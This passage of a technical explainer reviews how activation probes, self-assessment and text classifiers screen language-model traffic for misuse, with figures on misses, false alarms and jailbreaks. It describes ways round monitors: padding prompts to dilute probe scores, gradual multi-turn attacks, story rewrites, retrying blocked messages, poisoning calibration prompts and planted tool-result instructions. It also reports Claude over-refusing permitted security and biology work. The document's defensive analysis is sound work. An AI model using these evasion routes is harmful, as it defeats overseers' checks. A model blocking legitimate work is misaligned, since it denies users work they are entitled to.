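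One of the monitors that outperformed the probe was Llama-3.3-70B, the same model whose activations the probe used. The model could therefore distinguish high-stakes conversations better than the probe's results suggested. However, prompting it as a separate monitor takes a lot of compute because it has to process the whole conversation again.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids most of this cost. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

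The assessment takes little compute because the key-value cache still holds Claude's attention information for the conversation, so Claude only needs to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. Self-assessment falls between the two approaches. Like a probe, it reuses the guarded model's internal computation, but it uses the whole model to make the final judgement and gives its verdict in words.

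*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that Anthropic's method added less than 2% to computation on real traffic. According to the article, Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate ones. In the first stage, only the assessment counted towards the training penalty, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations it was judging.

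On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they do not count any misuse that both missed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since the method came into use in June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

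Larger models were much better at assessing themselves. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested four model sizes at a 1% false positive rate, and the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud in testing. These results fit the view that detection is a capability and suggest that models can apply a general understanding of harm to categories they were not trained on.

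A false positive rate of 1% is ten times what Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed their classifiers on WildChat. It would be too high for a system that blocks answers, but a mistaken self-assessment does not interrupt the user, and reviewers can start with the cases that have the highest priority scores.

Using the same model to answer a request and assess it for misuse is also risky. If an attacker has misled Claude into treating a request as part of a harmless story, Claude may make the same mistake when it assesses the request. An attacker could also add text intended to influence the assessment. The same deception would not necessarily work on a separate text classifier.

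Self-assessment begins only after Claude has finished writing, so it cannot stop a response partway through. A service could hold back every answer until the assessment is complete, but users would no longer see answers as they are written, and this might not provide much protection. In a test that used self-assessment to block answers live, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. Attackers can see which message was blocked, reword it and try again. Anthropic instead keeps the assessments hidden and uses them to find suspicious accounts. It still relies on probes and text classifiers to halt answers in progress.

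## Does a probe still work on traffic unlike its training data?

A developer trains a probe on a few thousand labelled exchanges, but users then send whole code repositories, conversations that gradually change direction, and languages absent from the training data. Researchers call this difference between training data and actual use a distribution shift. The most detailed evidence on how it affects probes comes from Kramár and colleagues, who focused their study of Gemini 2.5 Flash on this problem and concluded that probes are fragile under such shifts.

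### How the Gemini study tested for shifts

The probes read only the user's input and scored it for requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), but only 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no long prompts. The long test prompts nearly filled Gemini's context window, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

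To make the long prompts, the researchers had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then joined their contents. They placed the harmful request at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository. A 50-token request is about one part in 18,000 of a prompt that long.

The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that opened with harmless or ambiguous security questions and became openly malicious over several turns. Other tests covered jailbreaks. The thresholds also had to work on new kinds of traffic, because the researchers set them using only short prompts. The ordinary prompts they used were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding.

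The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The overall test error also includes false alarms.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
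| Selected probe (maximum over windows) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

On short attacks, the plain attention probe did nearly as well as the probe the researchers finally selected. On long attacks, the attention probe missed almost nine in ten, and the linear probe missed nearly all of them.

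### How a long prompt dilutes the evidence

The cause is the step that combines the token scores. In the earlier example of ten tokens, one harmful token scored +6 and the other nine scored −2. Suppose an attacker pastes in harmless code until the prompt has 900,000 tokens, and every added token also scores −2:

| Rule | Score with 10 tokens | Score with 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.2 | −2.0 |
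| Attention weighting over the whole prompt | 4.9 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest attention-weighted window of ten | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Attention weighting solves this problem in a short prompt but can fail in a long one. In the example, the harmful token has a relevance of 4 and the others have 0, so it gets about 55 times as much weight as any one of them. Its share of the total weight is 86% in the short prompt, but only 0.006% among 900,000 other tokens. A larger difference in relevance would offset the extra tokens, but training only on short prompts does not require a probe to learn one.

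In the study's results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts but missed attacks, which is the pattern dilution would produce. The study's text, however, describes the probe as flagging too much on long prompts.

Long prompts are also hard for some text classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

### MultiMax and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues' first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

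score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the list of activations for token j after a small neural network has processed it, and vₕ is the list of weights for head h. Each head takes the highest score it gives any token in the prompt, and the probe adds up these scores. One head might respond most strongly to a line of attack code and another to the name of a target. Adding harmless text cannot lower either head's highest score.

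A probe that a single high-scoring token can trigger can raise more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to trigger the probe, and such errors were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering it. A probe that used MultiMax in both training and testing missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts.

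The selected probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest window:

v̄ₜ = (aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

In these formulas, vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its attention weight. The weights only need to distinguish a token from its nine neighbours, so prompt length no longer affects them. An isolated high score also has less effect than under MultiMax, unless the probe gives that token a large attention weight. A probe with this design, trained without any long prompts, missed 3.03% of long attacks.

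Training the attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its miss rate to 1.34%. The old design can therefore handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but this training takes 22 times as much compute. The test contained at most a few hundred long attacks that did not overlap with the training data, so the difference between 1.34% and 3.03% is only a few prompts.

The researchers also tried the new designs on public classification tasks where the training and test data came from the same source. The plain attention probe did as well as any of them on these tasks, so an ordinary test of this kind would not have revealed its weakness.

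### Letting a program search for designs

AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, found similar solutions. In one run, it wrote and tested about 2,500 designs. An early success added learned weights for the heads to MultiMax. The final, more complicated design multiplies each value by a learned gate, then keeps both the highest and the lowest result across the prompt.

According to Kramár and colleagues, the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. Some of the apparent progress during the run was noise, because a design could beat others because of a lucky random seed. Late in the run, the programs began to include baffling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers attribute to a prompt that had asked for crazy suggestions.

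The researchers fitted the final design's weights on short prompts alone, but the score that guided their search for a design included errors on some long ones. Its 2.53% test error is therefore not purely a result of learning from short prompts. They think this made little difference, partly because the design also did well on another model with other data.

### Multi-turn attacks remain a weakness

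The new designs helped much less with conversations that turn malicious gradually. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Probes that missed very few of them also flagged most harmless conversations about security.

The 41 training examples are an obvious possible cause. The probe's design may also be unsuitable for gradual attacks, in which each message may look acceptable and only the sequence reveals the purpose. The probe takes a maximum over short windows, which works well when a few tokens reveal the attack. Gemini's attention can carry information from earlier turns into later activations, but evidently not always in a form that the probe can use. The attention probe trained with added long prompts still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks.

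### Is the probe as good as Gemini itself?

Kramár and colleagues are not fully consistent about how their probes compare with language models. In their summary of results, they call the best probes comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In a figure caption, they describe these probes as better than language models, and in the main text they write that one variant, which uses windows in training and MultiMax in testing, outperforms all the language models. That variant had a test error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%.

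The stronger claims may be left over from an earlier version of the study. In calculating the overall test error, the researchers weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but they previously weighted it fifty times as heavily. Under the earlier weighting, the selected probe has a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%).

The order changes partly because a probe has an adjustable threshold. A developer can raise the threshold when false alarms matter more, while the prompted language models still return the same yes-or-no verdicts. At the higher threshold, the probe missed more attacks, including 39% of multi-turn attacks and 10% of long ones.

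The error bars are wide and overlap, so they don't establish whether the probe or Flash performs better. They also measure different things. The probe's error bars show how much its result might change if the researchers trained another hundred copies and again kept the best, while Flash's show only the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. The evidence supports calling the two comparable, though the probe is clearly worse on multi-turn attacks and possibly better on long prompts.

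### Holding out whole datasets

Google's test data is private, so other researchers cannot check how much the results depend on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a broader test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions, business emails, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read.

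Fomin trained each probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 91.2%, compared with 99.6% in an ordinary evaluation, where all the datasets are mixed and then split into training and test data. The AUC fell by 8.0 percentage points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

Ordinary splits hide this problem because a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If every business email in the training data is harmless, the probe can learn to treat the email format as evidence of harmlessness. This shortcut works equally well on test emails from the same collection, but fails when an attacker sends an email. Such clues are easy to find, since a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset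 from the activations 89% of the time.

Averages hide large differences between datasets. When Fomin held out AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, the Llama probe caught 91% of them at a threshold of 0.5, but it caught only 43% of those in HarmBench, another such list. Results can differ even more between guarded models. The Llama probe caught 99% of one set of injections against agents, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

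Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, but none closed the gap. Removing those directions improved accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and reduced it on another by 34, probably because some of them also carry information about harm. A more flexible probe did not help either. On Llama, a small neural network had an AUC of 84% on held-out datasets, compared with 91% for the linear probe.

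Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed the 14 clearest shortcuts from a probe built on sparse autoencoder features, its AUC barely changed. In one model, Gemma-4-12B, the pattern that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones differs between datasets, which David and Fomin offer as a related explanation. When they added an instruction to classify the input, these patterns became more similar and the AUC on an unfamiliar source rose from 74% to 93%.

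At similar false positive rates, Fomin's probe caught 65% of direct harmful requests, while Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 97%. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 60% compared with Llama Guard's 29%.

### Other languages

Chatbots serve users in many languages, but most safety data is in English. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 44% in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Khmer. A screen that doesn't rely on the model's refusals would be most useful in the languages where the model refuses the fewest harmful requests.

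Aziz and colleagues found that the activations still contained much of the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of request in ten widely used languages, and scored requests in the other languages by how far their activations lay in that direction. Harmful requests tended to score higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in English, so a threshold set on English would miss many of them. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

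Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this conclusion depends on easy test data. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The easy test compared harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions. The hard test used XSTest, the collection whose safe prompts share the alarming vocabulary of its unsafe ones. These are the AUCs for some of the languages on Qwen2.5-7B:

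| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

Changing the threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but it helps little with Amharic prompts, where the AUC is 56%, because the harmful and harmless ones have nearly the same range of scores.

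Poor translations may explain some of the decline, particularly in Amharic, which had the worst translations, but they do not explain all of it. The Telugu and Arabic translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, yet the AUC fell by 21 points in Telugu and 4 in Arabic. A second model showed the same pattern. The study used only 450 prompts per test and probes that read a single token, so the exact figures may not apply to a stronger probe. A developer who has tested a probe only on easy foreign-language prompts still knows little about how it will handle difficult ones.

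### Transcripts of agents at work

When a model works as an agent, its input fills with web pages, program output and the results of earlier steps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict if an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. Planted instructions are an attack on the user rather than misuse by the user, but the monitoring problem is similar.

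One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, reached an AUC of 92%. Gao then set its threshold on separate tasks, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of them. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Another probe, which read only the last token, had a threshold meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of tasks. It raised them on 18.7% because the test tasks differed from those Gao had used to set the threshold.

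The test was small, and each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so these rates do not apply to an agent that tries once. The repeated attempts do illustrate a general problem, which is that agents give a probe many chances to make a mistake. If each of ten harmless steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A threshold that looks strict for single messages may therefore be much too loose for a long task.

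### A new version of the guarded model

The probe's input changes when the developer updates the guarded model, even if users keep sending the same prompts. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged to modified versions. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes' performance. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, reduced their AUC by at least 5 points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

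The information the probes relied on had usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 damaged probes, though a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC.

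Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 updates between publicly released models and found almost no change in AUC. This fits Tsatsos's transfer results. Duan saw more damage, possibly because Duan's probes read the last token at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens and read the layer that worked best.

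The old thresholds often failed anyway. Shire and Kim had set each one to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but in 11 of 18 tests the update changed that rate by at least a factor of two. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%, although the AUC fell by less than a point. After the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe instead flagged far fewer harmless prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

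AUC measures only ranking, so it can miss a change in scores that makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

The developer can fix this with little effort by keeping a set of harmless prompts, running them through the new model, and moving the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report this repair in detail, it returned the false positive rate to its target without any new labels. Converting the activations, as Duan proposes, restored the rate less reliably and often left it well off target.

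The stored prompts need protection, however. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts that scored especially high, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of attacks.

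## How often does screening stop harmless work?

Because misuse is rare, most of a probe's flags are likely to be false alarms. Goodfire reports that its probes on Kimi K3 caught 93% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Suppose again that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. At these rates, the probes would raise 93 correct alarms and about 55,000 false ones, so about one flag in 590 would be correct.

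A flag still carries information. The probes are about 17 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one (93% divided by 5.5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 17. But those odds start at only 1 to 9,999. The same probes look much better where harmful exchanges are more common:

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
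|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |

Test collections often resemble the last row, which is one reason a probe that did well in testing can perform worse on real traffic. The first row is an assumption, because no company knows exactly how many of its users' exchanges are harmful.

### Escalating instead of blocking

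If a system with these error rates blocked every flagged exchange, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would lose about one answer a day. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless messages, but the probe would also miss more misuse. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, which still means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

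A false alarm is much less disruptive if the probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier. Suppose the second classifier clears 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives and confirms 95% of the harmful ones. About 550 false alarms and 88 correct ones remain, so roughly one refusal in seven is correct.

OpenAI uses a similar order when it monitors its own models for misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

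The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cleared about 99% of the exchanges that reached its second stage, even though the probe had already misclassified the harmless ones among them. The researchers tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without interrupting anyone. Per million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the whole system would have refused 500, or 0.05%.

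### What a refusal rate can hide

The 0.05% counts every refusal, right or wrong, because nobody has the true labels for a month of private conversations. The rate of wrongful refusals can therefore be no higher than 0.05%. If 100 of the 500 refusals were correct, for example, the system wrongly refused 400 harmless exchanges, or 0.04%.

The probe doesn't explain the improvement over the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, the figure Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use for comparison. Their own version of that older design, with separate text classifiers for input and output, refused 0.073% of production traffic. A single exchange classifier refused 0.038%, and a cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%. The system with the probe refused slightly more than these last two text-only designs, which came just before it.

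The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% is 140 exchanges per million. In return, the probe system used about an eighth of the computation and resisted attacks better, so the trade was probably worthwhile. The two systems also screened different Claude models, whose users may have asked different things, so the probe may have little to do with such a small gap.

All four systems screened only for help with CBRN weapons. A company that also screens for cyberattacks, fraud and other misuse will refuse more requests. Ten screens that each refused a different 0.05% of traffic would together refuse 0.5%.

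An average can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group. If 1% of traffic came from people working in chemistry and biology, and all the refusals fell on them, 5% of their exchanges would be refused. Refusals are probably concentrated in this way to some degree, since the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

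Kramár and colleagues measured how often screening for cyberattacks stops harmless work, testing several kinds of harmless traffic separately. For the short look-alikes, or hard negatives, cybersecurity experts collected questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from people learning on security training platforms. One example is a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the software Apache Struts. The multi-turn look-alikes were synthetic conversations that developed like an attack but never became malicious.

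| Harmless traffic | Flagged by the selected probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of short attacks, so their false positives on short prompts are easy to compare. The probe flagged 6.71% of look-alikes, about half as many as Flash, but more than twice as many ordinary prompts as Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the probe on look-alikes but missed 16% of short attacks.

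The results for look-alikes come from few examples. The percentages are consistent with 10 and 21 flags among 149 security questions, and 7 and 12 flags among 61 conversations. The probe's higher error rate on ordinary short prompts is much better established, because the test included more than 33,000 of them.

Which classifier wrongly flags more prompts depends on how many of them are look-alikes. If 1% of a million short prompts are look-alikes, the probe wrongly flags about 7,600 and Flash about 4,400. The probe would wrongly flag fewer than Flash only if look-alikes made up more than about 5% of the traffic. They might be that common in a tool for security teams, but that seems unlikely in a general chatbot.

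The probe's 0.7% is 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Kramár and colleagues tested the probe without a second stage and on coding prompts. Those prompts resemble cyberattack requests more closely than most conversations resemble requests for a chemical weapon.

### How a threshold encodes values

A developer who sets a threshold has to decide how many interrupted users are worth one stopped attack. Kramár and colleagues made this choice explicit by minimising a weighted average of the error rates:

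weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of traffic and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a look-alike. The researchers say they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt but can accept occasionally flagging a look-alike.

The weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that equals one missed attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose again that there are 100 attacks among a million exchanges. Missing one more attack raises the false negative rate by 1 percentage point, which adds 5 × 1 = 5 to the weighted sum. Flagging 1,000 more ordinary exchanges raises the false positive rate by 0.1 points, which adds 50 × 0.1 = 5. One missed attack therefore counts as much as 1,000 interrupted ordinary exchanges. If there were only 10 attacks in a million exchanges, it would count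 as much as 10,000.

Under the study's earlier weighting, a missed attack counted 1 instead of 5, so it equals only 200 interruptions in the same example. The researchers changed it because the probes were missing too many attacks. The same probe design gave these results under the two sets of weights:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
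| Look-alikes flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn look-alikes flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |

In the example of a million exchanges, moving from the first column of results to the second avoids interrupting about 4,900 ordinary users but lets through eight more attacks. People using the same design and measurements can still disagree about this trade, because it is worthwhile only if letting through one attack is less bad than interrupting about 600 users.

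The researchers chose thresholds using validation data that, according to the study's list of data sets, contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no look-alikes. The weight of 2 affected only how they scored the finished classifiers. They therefore set the thresholds without accounting for the people most likely to have a harmless request blocked. A developer could correct this by adding look-alikes to the validation data, or by setting a separate limit on how many of them the system may flag.

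No measurement can establish how heavily to weigh missed attacks against interrupted harmless work, because that depends on how much harm each would do. Missing a request for a crude phishing email is much less serious than missing one for help with a pathogen, so a developer has good reason to use different thresholds for different subjects.

### Complaints in 2026

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company initially diverted almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic justified the strictness with tests suggesting that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon help they could not find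 elsewhere.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut these diversions by about 85% across its products, after spending several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifiers' constitution. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now get through far more often, but the safeguards still restrict work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

If people kept asking similar questions, the 85% figure means that about 85% of the earlier diversions concerned requests that Anthropic now allows. It is not a false positive rate, and it does not show how many of the remaining diversions are mistakes. Constantin points out that the line is hard to draw because developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

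Many of the early diversions also happened because the classifier correctly applied a rule that was too broad. The rule covered nearly all of biology, including questions about blood tests. A more accurate probe would only have applied it more consistently, so the rule itself had to change.

Security professionals have made similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes researchers whose simple requests, such as analysing code, set off Fable 5's filters. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* that safety filters were hindering investigations of real attacks, and that Claude had refused to read another AI agent's code.

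In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking the programming agent Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project the engineer controlled. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also wants to test whether published attack code could work against their company's own services, but complains that Claude refuses and suggests an older model, which also resists.

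As Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, this is one person's experience, and the post does not identify the Claude model. The post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, which suggests that others recognised the problem. But it does not show how often the problem occurs, since people whose work goes smoothly have little reason to write about it.

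Anthropic's systems combine trained refusals, probes and text classifiers, and users usually cannot tell which one blocked a request. None of the people who complained identified a probe as the cause, so their complaints can't be used to determine whether probes block more legitimate work than text classifiers do.

The engineer argues more broadly that safeguards burden honest users while criminals switch to open models that have none. This argument is strongest for routine work. According to Cornelißen, the engineer finished the security review with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and an attacker could presumably have done the same. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, and Anthropic bases its case for strict biology safeguards on such tasks.

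### What developers can do about false alarms

The most direct way to fix a classifier that confuses defence with attack is to train it on look-alikes. However, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected still flagged 6.71% of new look-alikes, although its training data had included similar ones. Experts also have to find and label the examples, and they may disagree about which requests are harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest generating synthetic examples close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden content, and using training data that better represents real traffic.

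A second stage removes most false alarms on ordinary traffic, but it may do less for security professionals. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had to confirm every flag the probe raised, and the two made unrelated mistakes, the share of look-alikes flagged would fall from 6.71% to about 0.9%. If Flash misjudged the same prompts as the probe, the share would not fall at all. Good results on ordinary traffic don't show how much the second stage helps with look-alikes, so a developer has to test the whole cascade on them.

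Anthropic hands flagged Opus 5 requests to a weaker model. This may be good enough for a student with a biology question, but it helps less when a researcher needs the stronger model.

Verified access adjusts the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. If one in 100,000 exchanges from verified users were harmful, only about one in 5,900 of the Kimi K3 probes' flags on them would be right, so a flag alone would be little reason to interrupt these users. However, an attacker who steals a verified account or passes the check dishonestly also gets weaker screening.

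Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program of this kind. The engineer complains that applicants wait several business days, submit an identity card or passport, give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be turned down. Such a process may suit a company planning a security test next month, but it does little to help a student with homework due tomorrow or a team responding to an attack.

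Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, explicitly permits security research on systems that the user owns or operates. According to Cornelißen, a block is also not in itself evidence of a violation under the policy. This protects blocked users from being treated as offenders, but their work is still stopped. The classifier can detect a request to find vulnerabilities, but it usually cannot check who owns the system.

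An appeal has the same weakness if the decision arrives days later. Appeals are more useful for reversing account penalties and giving the developer labelled examples of mistakes. Those examples would be a biased sample, because many harmless users will rephrase the request or go elsewhere instead of appealing, and some attackers will appeal.

Reviewing a random sample of refusals would give a better estimate of the error rate. If reviewers read 400 refusals and judged 300 of them harmless, the company could conclude that about 75% of its refusals were mistakes, give or take 4 percentage points. But the reviewers would have to read users' conversations, which a company with a data-retention exemption may want to keep private.

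## Can jailbreaks get past the screen?

Attackers have found ways past every well-tested screen, including one that uses a probe. The screens differ in how much effort this takes and how useful the model's answers are afterwards. Published success rates are hard to compare because evaluators run three different kinds of test:

| Test | What the attacker can do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
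| Recorded jailbreaks | Nothing new, because the evaluator replays existing attacks | The screen stops attacks that are already known |
| Adaptive attacks | Try the defence, see what gets through and change the attack | People with similar skill, time and access would probably struggle too |
| Attacks with access to the weights | Study the guarded model's activations, or change the model | The screen does not rely on keeping the model secret |

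*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker created or selected it using the output of the monitor or a similar one. Rewording a request until the model stops refusing does not count, because the attacker has adapted only to the model.

### Recorded jailbreaks

In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended both models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic considered it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The models returned with a new classifier, which may not be a probe. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This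 is a good result on one known attack, but it does not show how well the classifier blocks modified versions.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran a much broader test of this kind (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

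These results cover each company's whole set of safeguards, so they do not show how much any probe contributed. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search for weaknesses in a live system. They consider these attacks particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run at this scale.

### Old jailbreaks and new disguises

The Gemini study shows how much the choice of test can matter. Kramár and colleagues took the short cyberattack requests from their test set and applied a list of published jailbreaks to them. For a second test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a story. An automated check then confirmed that the model's response to the story was actually harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

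| Classifier | Plain requests | Recorded jailbreaks | Requests rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Same probe, combining scores with MultiMax | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

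The selected probe missed twice as many of the stories as Flash did, though a developer who looked only at recorded jailbreaks would prefer the probe. The probe caught more requests with a jailbreak added than without one, possibly because published jailbreaks often contain strange text or unusual instructions that raise its score. A story can hide the request without adding such clues.

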